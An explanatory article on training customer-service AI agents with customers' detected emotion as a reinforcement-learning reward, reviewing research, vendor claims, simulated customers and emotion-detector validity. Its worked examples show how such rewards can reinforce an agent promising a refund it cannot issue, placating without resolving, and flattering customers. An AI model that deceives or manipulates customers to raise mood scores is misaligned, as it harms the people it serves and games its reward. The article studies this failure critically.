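# Training service agents on detected customer emotion as a reward signal

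## What does it mean to train a service agent on customers' emotions?

A service agent is an AI system that handles customers' requests in conversation and may act for the company, for example by issuing a refund or changing a booking. Companies use these agents in chat, email and phone calls, alongside or instead of human agents. An emotion detector is separate software that infers from a person's words, voice or face how positive or negative that person seems, and gives this as a number, the emotion score. Researchers often call this score "sentiment".

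Developers can train a service agent using customers' emotion scores as a reward, so that the agent learns to give high-scoring replies more often. The agent may learn a tact that no one knows how to write down as rules, but it may also learn to tell people what they like to hear.

### How a reward changes an agent

The method is reinforcement learning, which treats the model as a *policy*, a rule that assigns a probability to each possible reply. The policy produces a reply, and a scoring procedure gives it a number, the *reward*. A training algorithm then adjusts the model to make high-reward replies more probable and low-reward replies less probable. Developers repeat this cycle many thousands of times.

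*Human-centric dialog training via offline reinforcement learning* (Jaques, Shen and colleagues, 2020) describes how this works in conversation. The state is everything said so far, and the action is the choice of the next word or word fragment from a vocabulary of about 20,000. Once the utterance is complete, a person replies, and the reward comes from that reply. Training aims to maximize the total reward over the whole conversation, counting later rewards somewhat less than immediate ones. It can therefore still favor an unwelcome sentence if the conversation recovers afterward.

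Training can only strengthen what the agent already does sometimes. OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning*, a guide for developers, describes the process as sampling many answers and favouring the best, and warns that a model with a 0% success rate at a task cannot improve this way. If a service agent never offers a repair instead of a refund, even a large reward for repairs will not teach it to offer them.

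### A refund request on day 45

Suppose a customer asks for a refund 45 days after purchase. The company rules set a limit of 30 days, but the warranty still covers the product. The agent can:

- (a) refuse correctly and offer a warranty repair;
- (b) promise a refund it cannot issue;
- (c) apologise warmly and offer nothing;
- (d) refuse curtly.

Suppose the policy starts out choosing (a) 50% of the time, (d) 30%, (c) 15% and (b) 5%. These numbers are invented, but any real policy has some such spread. If the reward depends on whether the agent followed the company rules and found the best remedy available, training will make (a) more common. If the reward depends on how pleased the customer's next message sounds, the outcome is much less certain. Customers might respond well to a tactful refusal with an offer of repair, but if they sound more pleased when promised money, (b) will become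 more common.

### Emotion, score, rating and resolution

People who discuss "customer satisfaction" often slide between four things that the refund request pulls apart.

The *emotion felt* is what the customer actually feels, which can change within the hour. The *emotion score* is a number that a detector computes from outward signs, or that a simulated customer (a language model playing the customer during training) outputs for its own emotional state. The *satisfaction rating* is the customer's answer when asked how satisfied they are, usually on a short scale after the conversation. *Resolution* means that the customer's problem is actually solved, or that the agent correctly refused the request and gave the best available alternative.

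After reply (b), the customer feels relieved, the detector probably returns a high score, and a survey sent within minutes may well get a top rating. But the refund never arrives, and by the time the customer's mood turns, the score and the rating have already been recorded. Reply (a) is a resolution even if the customer is still grumbling. Reply (c) is *placating*, meaning it improves the customer's mood without fixing the problem. Reply (d) applies the company rules correctly but is not a resolution, because the customer never hears about the repair. It would deserve a low emotion score, and a reward based on emotion would rightly push the agent away from it.

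Researchers have differed over how closely users' sentiment reflects their satisfaction. Shi and Yu (2018), in *Sentiment Adaptive End-to-End Dialog Systems*, called user sentiment "a direct reflection of user satisfaction". Two years later, Jaques and colleagues described knowing when a person is satisfied with a conversation as an unsolved problem.

### Three uses of an emotion score

Most companies that compute emotion scores use them to monitor service quality. NiCE's *AI-powered sentiment in action* (2025), a vendor's account of two of its clients, gives fairly typical examples. T-Mobile has tracked sentiment since 2017, and its managers follow daily and weekly totals on dashboards. PayPal's supervisors look for human agents whose calls score unusually low or high, then listen to the recordings and coach the agents. A PayPal manager compares the score to a dowsing rod because supervisors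 use it to decide where to start looking.

The agent can also take the score as an input, alongside the customer's words, and use it to change its tone or offer more help in its next reply. Shi and Yu tried this on a bus-information system. The system chose the right action at every turn in 6.55% of dialogues with a sentiment label among its inputs, compared with 6.05% without one. They also noticed that it gave annoyed callers a fuller prompt with an example answer, while the ordinary system repeated its question.

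Training an agent on customers' emotions means using the emotion detector's score as the reward. The score then changes the agent's policy, and with it the replies that later customers receive, so the detector's mistakes matter more. A supervisor who plays the recording of a PayPal call can notice that the detector took sarcasm for delight, but probably nobody plays the recordings in a training run of many thousands of conversations.

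### Why developers want this reward

The main technical appeal of an emotion score is that it is available after every customer message. A service agent traditionally learns from task success, which is known only when the conversation ends. If a twelve-turn conversation fails, that single result does little to show which turn went wrong, and training converges slowly.

Once a detector exists, it also removes the need to label conversations by hand. Shi and Yu stressed that the signal does not depend on the user's goal. The same detector could in principle serve a bus line and a bank without anyone having to define success for each, as a success check requires.

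A detector can also score every customer who writes or speaks, while surveys capture only a fraction of them. Fin's *Why an AI-driven Customer Experience Score will replace human-surveyed CSAT* (customer satisfaction) reports that among clients of Fin, a company that sells service agents, surveys went out after 39% of conversations and 21% of recipients answered, so only about 8% of conversations received a rating. Fin suggests that the people who answer tend to be either delighted or furious.

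People rarely give deliberate feedback, even when they only have to press a button. Jaques and colleagues told their users to vote chatbot replies up or down, but the users seldom did. The researchers concluded that such votes are too sparse to train on and that implicit signals such as sentiment work better. Their results support the first conclusion more than the second. On a seven-point scale, new users rated the chatbot trained on user sentiment at 2.60 for quality and the one trained on votes at 2.53, a difference well within the margins of error of about half a point.

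Another argument comes from appraisal theory in psychology, which holds that emotion results from a person's evaluation of a situation. Feng, Lin and colleagues (2024) applied this to service in *Infusing Emotions into Task-oriented Dialogue Systems*. They argued that customers should feel positive emotion when they reach their goal and negative emotion when they fail, so their emotion along the way should carry information about success. This argument is sensible if the customer can tell, during the conversation, whether the goal has been reached, but the customer who receives reply (b) cannot.

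### From bus timetables to booking agents

Shi and Yu ran the first experiment in this line of research that bears directly on service. Using recordings of calls to an automated bus-information line, they labelled 517 caller turns by hand as neutral (254), negative (253) or positive (10). Callers rarely show excitement on such a line, so the detector trained on these labels in effect detected annoyance. They then trained a small dialogue system with simulated callers, whose sentiment they sampled from real calls at a comparable point in the conversation.

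The system's task success rose from 92.4% to 94.3% with the best emotion reward, and every version of the reward made conversations shorter. The gain is small but statistically reliable. It is hard to say how much of it came from emotion, because matching real data covered only 36% of the simulated turns. For the rest, the best version penalized the system for repeating a question, and added a further penalty for interruptions. A designer could impose the repetition penalty without an emotion detector. A cruder version, which filled the gaps with randomly drawn sentiment, reached 93.8%.

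Emotion was also only an addition to the reward in this experiment. The system still got its largest reward for completing the task. In one published example, it earned the full reward for completing the task by correctly telling the caller that no bus matched the request.

Jaques and colleagues collected about 45,000 exchanges between real people and chatbots, computed signals such as the user's sentiment and laughter from the text, and trained new chatbots on them. Eighty people then talked to the new chatbots. In a comparison of training methods, the best one drew more positive sentiment and more laughter than the original chatbot did, but testers rated the new bots lower. Summed over quality, fluency, diversity, relatedness and empathy, the best method scored 12.2 against 16.0 for the original. The researchers attributed the lower ratings to repetitiveness, because the bots had narrowed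 their conversation to the few things that had earned high rewards in a limited set of data. Bots trained on a single signal came closer to the original, scoring 14.4 with user sentiment alone and 15.5 with a reward for avoiding repetition. The study is an early case of mood and judged quality moving in opposite directions, but these were chat companions with no problem to solve, so the result transfers only loosely to service agents.

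Firdaus, Ekbal and Bhattacharyya (2022) applied sentiment and reinforcement learning to customer care with *PoliSe*. Their system learned from customer-service conversations on Twitter to turn neutral replies into polite ones that suited the customer's sentiment, and it outperformed the baseline models. They evaluated the replies only as text and did not use them to resolve real customers' cases.

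Feng and colleagues built the most complete system of the period, EmoLoop, for tasks such as finding a restaurant or booking a hotel. EmoLoop uses the customer's emotion as an input, in the tone of its replies, and in the reward, along with task success. The researchers trained its policy on 15,000 conversations with a simulated customer. The simulated customer's average sentiment, on a scale from −1 to 1, was 0.405 with EmoLoop and 0.337 with an otherwise similar system that didn't use emotion. Task success was 53.1% with EmoLoop and 55.6% with the other system, a difference within the noise.

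The results were better with people. Paid online participants received a made-up goal, talked to both systems and reported whether they had reached it. Success rose from 79.8% to 91.7%, and participants' rating of their own sentiment rose from 3.85 to 4.15. This is evidence that attention to emotion can help a service agent do its job, though a pleasant agent may have made participants more generous when judging whether they had succeeded.

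It is less clear whether the reward caused the improvement. When Feng and colleagues kept emotion in the input and the reward but removed it from the replies, the simulated customer's sentiment was no longer distinguishable from that with the system without emotion. They also built an agent on the language model Llama 2 that recognised emotion and adjusted its tone but was never trained on any reward. Its success rate with people rose too, from 81.9% to 89.4%. The researchers suggest that reinforcement learning may explain EmoLoop's larger gain, but they concede that the ratings of the two kinds of system are not directly comparable. They write bluntly in their ethics statement that the system "learns how to manipulate human emotional state".

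### What companies say they do

No company has publicly documented a deployed service agent trained mainly on emotion scores. Hume AI, a New York start-up, comes closest. Its voice interface, EVI, appeared in 2024, and Biometric Update's *Robots that know if we're sad or happy are coming* listed customer service among the intended applications. Hume AI's *Emotional intelligence for any application* promised a product that learns from users' reactions by "optimizing for happiness and satisfaction". Its *The empathic conversational AI toolkit* uses the phrase "optimized for user satisfaction through reinforcement learning for human expression". The company now also offers its measurements to other developers as a reward signal, according to its *Emotional intelligence is a training time property not a prompt*. These marketing statements don't specify how much weight expression carries in the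 reward, and EVI is a general voice interface on which other firms build their own agents.

Fin, formerly Intercom, has said more about training for service. Salesforce (2026) completed its acquisition of the company in September and puts the agent's average resolution rate at 76%. Fin's glossary entry *Reinforcement Learning* lists "CSAT and sentiment scores" among the feedback signals that customer service provides, along with resolution, corrections by human agents, and efficiency. The entry describes what is possible in the industry. VentureBeat's *Intercom's new post-trained Fin Apex 1.0 beats GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6* describes reinforcement learning grounded in real resolution outcomes for Apex 1.0, the model Fin put into service in March 2026. Fin advertises 8.6% more confirmed resolutions and 16.5% fewer hallucinations (invented facts) for the successor, Apex 2.0, but makes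 no comparable claim about customers' mood.

Intercom's *Announcing Fin Apex* (2026) says that "soft factors" such as pleasantness and attentiveness matter in service. Since December 2025, the score that the company's clients use to monitor their conversations has included emotion, along with customer effort, answer quality and complaints about products and policies, according to Intercom's *CX Score is now more actionable than ever* (2025). But Fin has not said that it uses the score in training.

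OpenAI describes an approach in between for its own support agent. Staff flag strong and weak conversations, and the company turns these into automatic tests of whether the agent solved the issue politely and clearly. The tests guide the agent's behaviour. The standard for good manner comes from examples supplied by human agents and is not inferred from the customer's mood.

Fin's pricing probably explains some of this caution. VentureBeat reports that Fin charges its clients $0.99 per resolved interaction and counts an issue as resolved when no human agent had to step in, so the company earns nothing from a cheerful customer who still needs a human agent.

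## How is a customer's emotion turned into a reward?

All the designs use the same loop. The agent replies, the customer reacts, a model classifies the reaction as an emotion, a rule converts the emotion into a number, and the training algorithm uses that number to adjust the agent's policy. The designs differ mainly in the rule, which can determine whether training reinforces an honest refusal or a false promise.

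### One pass through the loop

LUSTER, a successor to EmoLoop from the same group, handles the same sort of booking request. *All Learning Has an Emotional Basis, So Does Task-Oriented Dialogue* (Feng, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes each step. When a message comes in, LUSTER's language model labels the customer's emotion, works out what the customer is asking for and queries a database. It then picks an action, such as offering a particular train, chooses one of five manners, such as apologetic or enthusiastic, and writes the reply. A simulated customer produces the next message, together with one of seven emotion labels: satisfied, excited, neutral, apologetic, fearful, dissatisfied or abusive. A lookup turns this label into +1 for a positive emotion, 0 for neutral and −1 for a negative one.

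The simulated customer outputs its own emotion label, so the reward needs no emotion detector. But the lookup that converts labels to rewards loses detail, because it scores both a dissatisfied customer and an abusive one as −1.

For the last step, LUSTER uses proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard algorithm. PPO requires an *advantage* for each reply, which measures how much better the reply did than the policy usually does at that point. A positive advantage makes the reply more probable, a negative one makes it less probable, and an advantage of zero does neither. PPO also keeps each update small. Once a reply's probability has moved by a set proportion, the algorithm gives no further credit for moving it, and a penalty keeps the new policy close to the old one. A single delighted customer therefore has almost no effect on the policy, but the effects of a slight preference accumulate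 when it recurs in thousands of conversations.

### A fixed value for each emotion

The simplest rule uses the looked-up value as the reward:

reward = M(e), where M is +1, 0 or −1

Here e is the customer's emotion after the reply. The rule is easy to audit, but adding up the rewards over a conversation during training favours keeping a happy customer talking, because ten pleasant turns earn 10 while a problem solved pleasantly in three turns earns 3. With an angry customer it favours a quick end, because each further turn risks another −1.

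The rule also credits the agent for moods that the latest reply did not cause. *Bimodal Speech Emotion Recognition Using Pre-trained Language Models* (Heusser, Freymuth and colleagues, 2019) notes that moods last longer than emotions. One good turn may cheer a caller up for the rest of the call, and the detector will then label as "happy" later turns that it would otherwise have labeled neutral.

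### The change since the last turn

Heusser and colleagues' remedy was to reward the change in emotion. This was a short proposal in a paper mostly about recognising emotion in speech, and they did not test it. A detector usually gives a probability P(e) for each emotion. Subtracting the previous turn's probability gives the change, ΔP(e), and the reward is a weighted sum of the changes:

reward = Σ f(e) · ΔP(e)

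The weight f(e) is positive for pleasant emotions and negative for unpleasant ones, for example −1 for anger. Over a conversation, the changes in mood add up to the final mood minus the starting mood, provided training counts all turns equally. Prolonging a pleasant chat then adds no reward. If a caller arrives furious and leaves calm, the agent gets a good total reward, even if the caller never sounds happy.

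This version still punishes an agent for delivering bad news. Heusser and colleagues warned that a system which has to be "the proverbial bearer of bad news" should not count the expected unhappiness as a failure. They proposed subtracting the reaction that such a message would normally get:

reward = Σ f(e) · [ΔP(e) − expected ΔP(e)]

In the refund request on day 45, again with invented numbers, the detector estimates the probability of anger at 0.30 before the agent's reply. After reply (a), the correct refusal with an offer of repair, it rises to 0.50. With a weight of −1 for anger and no change in happiness, the uncorrected reward is −0.20. If a refusal normally raises the probability of anger by 0.35, the expected reward is −0.35. The corrected reward is then −0.20 + 0.35 = +0.15, which is positive because this refusal raised the probability of anger less than refusals normally do.

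The correction also removes most of the reward for reply (b), the false promise. People are normally delighted to hear that they will get their money back, so their delight is expected and the correction subtracts it. In this example, the honest refusal gets a higher corrected reward than the false promise.

Subtracting the normal reaction also cancels the delight of a customer who was owed a refund and got one. The remaining reward mostly reflects the agent's manner, so a separate measure has to check the outcome. The correction also depends on a good estimate of the normal reaction, which Heusser and colleagues suggest could come from a second neural network. That network would need as input what the agent announced, but not how the agent phrased it. Given the full wording of a curt refusal, it would predict the anger that the curtness causes, and subtracting that anger would remove the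 penalty for being curt. The 2019 proposal does not settle how to separate the content of an announcement from its phrasing.

### A score at the end of the conversation

Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *RLVER*, wait until the conversation is over. RLVER stands for "reinforcement learning with verifiable emotion rewards", and its purpose is to train a model to comfort people with personal troubles. The simulated person has an emotion score between 0 and 100, which moves by up to 10 points after each reply. The conversation stops when the person's emotional goal is met, when the score falls to zero, or at a limit on the number of turns. The reward is the final score on a scale from 0 to 1:

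reward = final emotion score / 100

A conversation that dips to 20 and recovers to 80 earns a reward of 0.8, the same as one that climbs steadily to 80. This could suit an agent that has to refuse a request. The refusal may lower the score partway through, but offering a repair can restore it. Under the fixed-value rule, the same dip would permanently lower the total.

### Several replies to the same message

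LUSTER compares replies with one another. For each customer message, the policy writes six different replies and the simulated customer reacts to every one of them. Training then calculates what Feng and colleagues call the "emotion advantage":

emotion advantage = (score of this reply − mean score of the group) / standard deviation of the group

The standard deviation measures how widely the scores in the group spread. If all six replies get the same score, the comparison provides no training signal, so the group is dropped from training. The conversation then continues from one of the six replies, picked at random. GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), an alternative to PPO that RLVER also tried, makes the same kind of comparison within a group.

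Suppose the policy produces each of the four replies to the refund request once, and they receive these invented scores: 0 for (a), the correct refusal with a repair; +1 for (b), the false promise; 0 for (c), the warm apology with no help; and −1 for (d), the curt refusal. The mean is 0. The squared deviations are 0, 1, 0 and 1, which average 0.5, so the standard deviation is the square root of 0.5, or about 0.71. Dividing each score's deviation from the mean by 0.71 gives advantages of 0, +1.41, 0 and −1.41. Training therefore reinforces the false promise, discourages the curt refusal, and neither reinforces nor discourages the correct refusal and the warm apology.

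A real policy produces some replies more often than others. In the earlier example, it initially produced (a) 50% of the time, (d) 30%, (c) 15% and (b) 5%. The first row of the table repeats the group of four, and the rest shows the results of the same scores in two groups of six.

| Replies in the group | (a) correct refusal, repair | (b) false promise | (c) warm apology | (d) curt refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
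| One of each | 0 | +1.41 | 0 | −1.41 |
| Three (a), one (c), two (d) | +0.71 | none | +0.71 | −1.41 |
| Four (a), one (b), one (c) | −0.45 | +2.24 | −0.45 | none |

At the start, about two-thirds of groups contain a curt refusal and no false promise, as in the second row. The correct refusal scores above average in these groups, so training reinforces it and the agent improves. About a quarter of groups contain a false promise, which has the highest advantage in its group. As training makes curt refusals rarer and false promises more common, groups like the one in the third row become the most common. Once false promises outnumber curt refusals, the correct refusal usually scores below average, so training makes it less likely, even though its reward is the same as at the start.

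Comparing replies to the same message solves two problems. All six replies go to the same customer in the same mood, so an angry customer does not count against the agent. And if every reply delivers the same bad news, the customer's disappointment affects all the scores and cancels out, without the extra network that Heusser and colleagues needed. But the disappointment cancels out only if every reply is honest, because a reply that denies the bad news avoids it and scores higher than the rest.

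Dividing by the standard deviation can also magnify small differences in score. In the third row, the lone false promise gets +2.24 because it is rare, although it scored only one point higher than the other replies. On a finer scale, such as 0 to 100, a group whose scores differ by one or two points would change the policy as much as one whose scores differ by forty. Small quirks of the simulated customer can then affect training as much as real differences between replies.

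### Which turn earned the final mood?

Suppose the refund conversation takes six turns and the customer leaves content. The agent apologises in turn two, asks for a serial number in turn three, makes a brusque remark in turn four and offers the repair in turn five. Working out how much each turn contributed to the customer's mood at the end is called *credit assignment*.

A reward based on the customer's next reaction credits the reply just before it. This works for tone, but it can undervalue replies that only help later. Asking for a serial number in turn three may irritate the customer, yet the agent could not have arranged the repair without it. A reward based on the customer's final mood can instead credit poor replies. If the conversation ends at 80 out of 100, every turn shares in the 0.8 reward, including a brusque remark that the customer chose to overlook.

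The usual remedy is a *value function*, a second model that estimates, from the conversation so far, how much reward is still to come. If the estimate is 0.4 before the offer of repair and 0.7 after it, the offer gets credit for the difference of 0.3. Hong, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Interactive Dialogue Agents via Reinforcement Learning on Hindsight Regenerations*, use the standard equation:

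Q(s, a) = r + γ · V(s′)

Q(s, a) is the value of making the utterance a at point s in the conversation, r is the immediate reward, and V(s′) is the estimated value of the conversation that follows. The discount factor γ, applied to later rewards, is usually slightly below 1. In these dialogues r is zero until the end, so training has to carry the final reward backwards one step at a time.

Hong and colleagues add hindsight as a second source of credit. A language model reads a finished conversation and suggests a better utterance at some earlier point. Another model writes how the conversation might have continued, and a language model scores the new ending. Once a conversation has gone wrong, it is much easier to see that the agent should, for example, have asked for the serial number first. Their agents did better than existing ones with real people, but the tasks were mental health support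 and appeals for charity, where the agent's whole job is to influence the other person, so the method would need a separate test in customer service.

In LUSTER, the emotion advantage covers only the customer's next reaction, and a separate value function covers long-term task success. The task reward subtracts 1 point for each turn, adds 80 for success and subtracts 40 for failure. This design means the emotional part of the reward cannot credit a question that irritates the customer now but pleases them three turns later, although the task reward can.

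No credit rule can pass a reaction back to earlier replies if it comes after the last recorded message, as when a customer who received reply (b) gets angry later.

### Why most of the customers are simulated

LUSTER's comparison requires a customer's reaction to each of six replies at the same point in the same conversation. A real customer can react to only one, but a simulated customer can react to all six. Simulation also protects real people from the bad replies an agent tries during reinforcement learning as it learns which ones to avoid.

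*MIMESIS* (Phan, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) describes conversations with human users as expensive to collect, difficult to reproduce and hard to scale. Jaques and colleagues avoided simulation by training on recorded conversations, but a recording contains only the user's reaction to the reply the chatbot actually gave.

Using a simulated customer removes the risk that a detector will misread a real customer's emotion, but the simulated customer may react in ways that no real one would.

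### Inside RLVER's simulated person

RLVER takes its simulated people from SAGE, a test of how well language models handle other people's feelings. In *Sentient Agent as a Judge*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2025) build each simulated person from four parts.

The *persona* starts as a random set of an age, three character traits and three sentences the person might say to friends. A language model expands these into a profile with a name, job, habits and way of speaking. The *background* describes what has happened to the person, including the conflict and the remedies already tried, and gives rules for which kinds of reply will raise or lower the person's emotion. The *goal* is the open purpose of the conversation, which in RLVER is a heart-to-heart talk. The *hidden intention* is what the person really wants from the conversation and may not state outright.

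After each reply, the language model works through a fixed list of questions: what the reply was meant to convey, whether it fits the goal and the hidden intention, what the person is thinking, and how the person feels about the reply. The model then changes the score by between −10 and +10 and writes the next message to match the new score. When the score reaches 100, the person says thank you and goodbye.

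The hidden intention largely determines what earns reward. Wang and colleagues use eight hidden intentions across 500 training scenarios. In 66 scenarios, the person feels blameless and wants to hear the other side agree. In another 57, the person wants sincere praise for something they did. So in about a quarter of the scenarios, the simulated person is instructed to feel better when they receive agreement or praise, and the procedure does not check whether it is deserved. By contrast, 66 other scenarios call for a critical analysis of what went wrong, and 58 call for advice that will help.

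The same method would work for a refund desk. The persona might be a hurried parent, with a broken pushchair as the background and a refund as the goal. The hidden intention might be to hear that missing the deadline was not the parent's fault. Reply (a) would then score better if it also said this to the parent, whether or not it was true.

### What "verifiable" means here

In training on mathematics or programming, a reward is usually called verifiable when a program compares the answer with a known solution or runs the code. Wang and colleagues use the word in a weaker sense. They call their emotion scores verifiable and deterministic because the language model follows set steps to derive each one from the persona, the conversation and the goal, and writes out reasons for it. A reader can check whether the reasons fit the persona, but nobody checks the score against what a person felt.

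The emotion score depends heavily on the simulator's instructions. The researchers wrote a stricter version of the simulated person and gave both versions the same conversations and replies. The score rose after 52.4% of the replies with the original version and after 33.1% with the stricter one. Both versions followed the procedure, which offers no way to tell which of them is closer to real people.

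Zhang and colleagues tried to validate the score. It correlated at 0.82 with ratings on the Barrett-Lennard Relationship Inventory, a questionnaire psychologists use to assess relationships such as those in counselling, and at 0.79 with ratings of empathy in the conversation. These figures are weaker evidence than they look, because a language model, DeepSeek-V3, filled in the questionnaire instead of a person. It based its answers on the simulated person's written thoughts, which it had also produced, so the correlation shows that the model is consistent with itself.

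More encouragingly, the results do not depend heavily on one model. When Zhang and colleagues ran the simulated people on four language models, the rankings of ten chatbots correlated at 0.84 or higher. They also asked four people to read 100 conversations and say whether the person's emotion should go up or down. The simulator's direction matched an individual annotator's 85.3% of the time on average, while the annotators matched each other 78.5% of the time. This is decent evidence that the direction of the change is plausible. However, the comparison did not test the size of the change, which also affects the reward, and the annotators were judging a fictional character's feelings rather than reporting their own.

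LUSTER's reward contains a lot of noise because it depends on imperfect predictions of the simulated customer's emotion. The simulated customer learned from recorded dialogues in which people had labelled the customers' emotions, so its predictions can be compared with human labels. It scores 52.1% on macro F1, a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms and gives rare emotions the same weight as common ones. Some errors don't change the reward, since "satisfied" and "excited" both give +1.

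### How closely simulated customers match real ones

The most direct comparison of real and simulated customers in customer service uses τ-bench, a test in which an agent handles airline and retail requests under company rules. A language model normally plays the customer. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people play the customer instead and compared them with 31 simulators, using the same agent and the same 165 tasks.

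The simulated customers were much easier to deal with than the human ones. GPT-4o was polite in 49.0% of its turns, compared with 15.3% for people, and 1.0% of its turns were short, compared with 29.0% for people. Simulators tended to give all the details at once. When something went wrong, people complained or made accusations, while many simulators politely tried another approach. The agent succeeded with 63.6% of the human customers and up to 77.8% of the simulated ones.

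Zhou and colleagues scored how closely simulated customers resemble real people on an index from 0 to 100. The index combines six measures: how customers write, share information, ask for clarification, react to errors and rate the agent, and how often the agent succeeds with them. The best simulator scored 76.0, while different groups of people compared with each other scored 92.7. More capable models were not reliably better at playing customers, and a prompt meant to make one simulator more realistic lowered its score from 70.9 to 64.6.

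The best simulators did fairly well at reacting to errors, which matters most for an emotion reward. GPT-5.1 scored 88.1 on this part, compared with 93.5 for people. It was weakest on style, scoring 47.3 compared with 87.4. But the measure of reactions counts emotional and accusatory words anywhere in the conversation, so it can't show whether the simulator became annoyed at the right moment. The human customers were also playing a part, with none of their own money at stake, so real customers may well get angrier.

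Simulators also rated the agent more highly than people did. When Zhou and colleagues looked closely at GPT-5.1, they found that its ratings were higher by 18% of the scale for overall performance and by 55% for resemblance to a human. Inflated scores need not distort the reward, because LUSTER's comparison subtracts any bonus that a simulated customer adds equally to every reply. The harm comes when reactions vary too little. If a simulated customer takes a curt refusal as calmly as a tactful one, the agent gets the same score for both and so learns nothing about tact from them.

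The choice of simulator can also change the result. In *Lost in Simulation* (2026), the agent's success rate differed by nearly nine percentage points depending on which of two Claude models played the customer. Its success rates with simulated customers and with human participants in the United States differed by about 15 points on average across tasks of varying difficulty.

Some evidence is more favorable to simulators. *MirrorBench* (2026) cites an earlier study, SimulatorArena, in which simulators with detailed user profiles ranked AI assistants in much the same order as people did. This is encouraging because a reward only has to rank replies correctly. But the tasks were mathematics tutoring and document writing, where users have less reason to get angry, and ranking whole assistants is easier than ranking six replies to one message.

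Researchers have begun to train models to play users, and the choice of reward matters there too. In *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue*, Gandhi, Bhatia and Goodman (2026) first rewarded a simulator when another language model judged its message to be close in meaning to what the real person had said. The judge's scores rose throughout training, but the messages became wordy and over-accommodating, and human annotators never preferred them to real human messages in a blind comparison. When the researchers instead trained the simulator to reason first and then predict the actual human message, annotators preferred its messages to the real ones 49.75% of the time, close to the 50% expected if they could not tell the two apart. The dialogues were everyday conversations, and only two annotators took part.

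A judge may do better when asked whether a message could pass for the real user's. *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards* (2026) finds that rewarding such messages produces more human-like simulators than rewarding similarity does, although a language model did the scoring in that comparison. The paper still calls user simulation "a difficult task overall".

A customer simulator also needs to reproduce the range of real customers' behaviour, not just write convincing individual messages. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) notes that researchers usually assess simulators by individual responses or features, and instead compares the whole range of behaviour. An agent trained only on patient simulated customers will be unprepared for impatient real ones, even if each simulated customer is believable.

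Phan and colleagues address this problem with MIMESIS, a simulator trained in three stages. It first learns to predict what people say next in real conversations with AI assistants. It then learns from users' own accounts of why they sent a message and what they thought of the answer. Finally, it learns to imitate 13 awkward habits drawn from those accounts, such as changing the requirements midway or refusing to answer a clarifying question. Part of this last stage uses customer-support scenarios with company rules.

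On τ-bench, Phan and colleagues report that an agent running on GPT-5.5 succeeds with 63.6% of real users but with 82.4% to 84.4% of simulated users played by leading general models. With purpose-built simulators, the agent's success rate came within 10.3 points of the human figure. However, the human figure is identical to the one that Zhou and colleagues measured with an older agent, GPT-5.2. If it comes from that study, part of the gap between real and simulated users reflects a better agent rather than easier simulated customers.

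Agents trained with MIMESIS as the customer also did better than agents trained with GPT-5.5, across eight environments and with nine simulated users they had not met in training. This suggests that agents learn better from a more difficult and varied customer. However, the nine test users were also language models, and the agents were rewarded for completing the task. The MIMESIS experiments did not test whether a more realistic simulated customer also gives a more trustworthy emotion score.

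## How well can software tell what a customer feels?

Unlike simulated customers, real customers do not supply an emotion score, so rewarding an agent based on how they feel requires software that detects emotion from their face, voice or text. Developers usually test this software against labels from outside annotators who watched the video, heard the call or read the chat. A high score means that the software's guesses match the annotators', which is only useful if the annotators were right about what the customer felt.

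### From a smile to a feeling

*Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues, 2019) reviews the evidence on reading emotion from faces and sets out what would justify doing so. Its criteria apply equally to voices and messages.

Software that detects a smile and reports happiness makes what Barrett and colleagues call a reverse inference. It needs p(happiness | smile), the probability that a person is happy given that the person is smiling. Most experiments instead make people happy and count the smiles, which gives p(smile | happiness). Getting from the second probability to the first requires *reliability* (happy people usually smile) and *specificity* (people who are not happy usually don't). Both must *generalise* across situations and populations. The inference also needs *validity*, meaning that the person really is in the emotional state. Barrett and colleagues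 found that studies almost never address validity.

Specificity matters because most customers are not angry at any given moment. Suppose 100 of 1,000 video callers are angry and 23% of them scowl, while 5% of the other 900 scowl because they are concentrating or squinting at the screen. Software that treats every scowl as anger would raise 23 correct alarms and 45 false ones, so about two-thirds of its alarms would be false. The 23% is close to what experiments find, but the 5% is invented because most published studies do not report how often people make the expression without the emotion.

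The usual evidence that an emotion detector is valid is that its output matches the customer's own report. People forget what they felt and sometimes give the answer that sounds reasonable, but nobody else has access to the feeling. If the output matches bystanders' judgments but not the customer's report, the detector has measured how the customer comes across rather than what the customer feels.

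### Faces

In a typical experiment, people watch film clips meant to arouse an emotion while researchers code their facial movements. Durán and Fernández-Dols (2021), in *Do Emotions Result in their Predicted Facial Expressions?*, pooled studies of this kind for happiness, sadness, anger, disgust, fear and surprise. On average, the full predicted expression accompanied the emotion 13% of the time, or 23% when partial expressions were counted. The correlation between how strongly people said they felt an emotion and how strongly their faces showed it averaged 0.30. Durán and Fernández-Dols concluded that these emotions do not reliably occur together with their predicted expressions.

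In reply, *Emotions do reliably co-occur with predicted facial signals* (2023) draws the opposite conclusion from the same analysis. It argues that the association is up to 1.5 times the size of the average effect in social psychology, and would be larger still if the analysis had not excluded some relevant studies. Other defenders make a weaker claim, that expressions are meaningful even without a one-to-one match to six emotions. Their commentary on the 2019 review, described in the Association for Psychological Science's *Weaknesses in Emotion-Expression Research Outlined in New Report*, calls for researchers to measure the body, the voice and head movements as well.

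The two camps are mostly answering different questions. A correlation of 0.30 is respectable evidence that facial expressions and feelings are linked. But it is a poor basis for scoring one customer at one moment, because differences in feeling account for only about 9% (0.30 squared) of the differences in expression.

In the largest recent study, facial expressions predicted average feelings much better when averaged across many people than when taken from one recording. *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures* (Cowen, Brooks and colleagues, 2024) used 45,231 webcam recordings of people reacting to 2,185 short videos and reporting what they felt. The averaged expressions of everyone who watched a video correlated with their average reported feelings at 0.70 in the United States and 0.80 in Japan, after correction for sampling error. For a single recording, the correlations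 fell to 0.26 and 0.14. These weak results did not come from a sceptic of the technology, since the lead author founded Hume AI. Even the lower figures measure how well a recording predicts what viewers felt on average, not what the person in it felt. Participants were also told to use their faces expressively, which customers have no reason to do.

This suggests that facial scores may help in judging a reply when they are averaged over a thousand customers who received it, but that one customer's face is weak evidence of what that customer feels.

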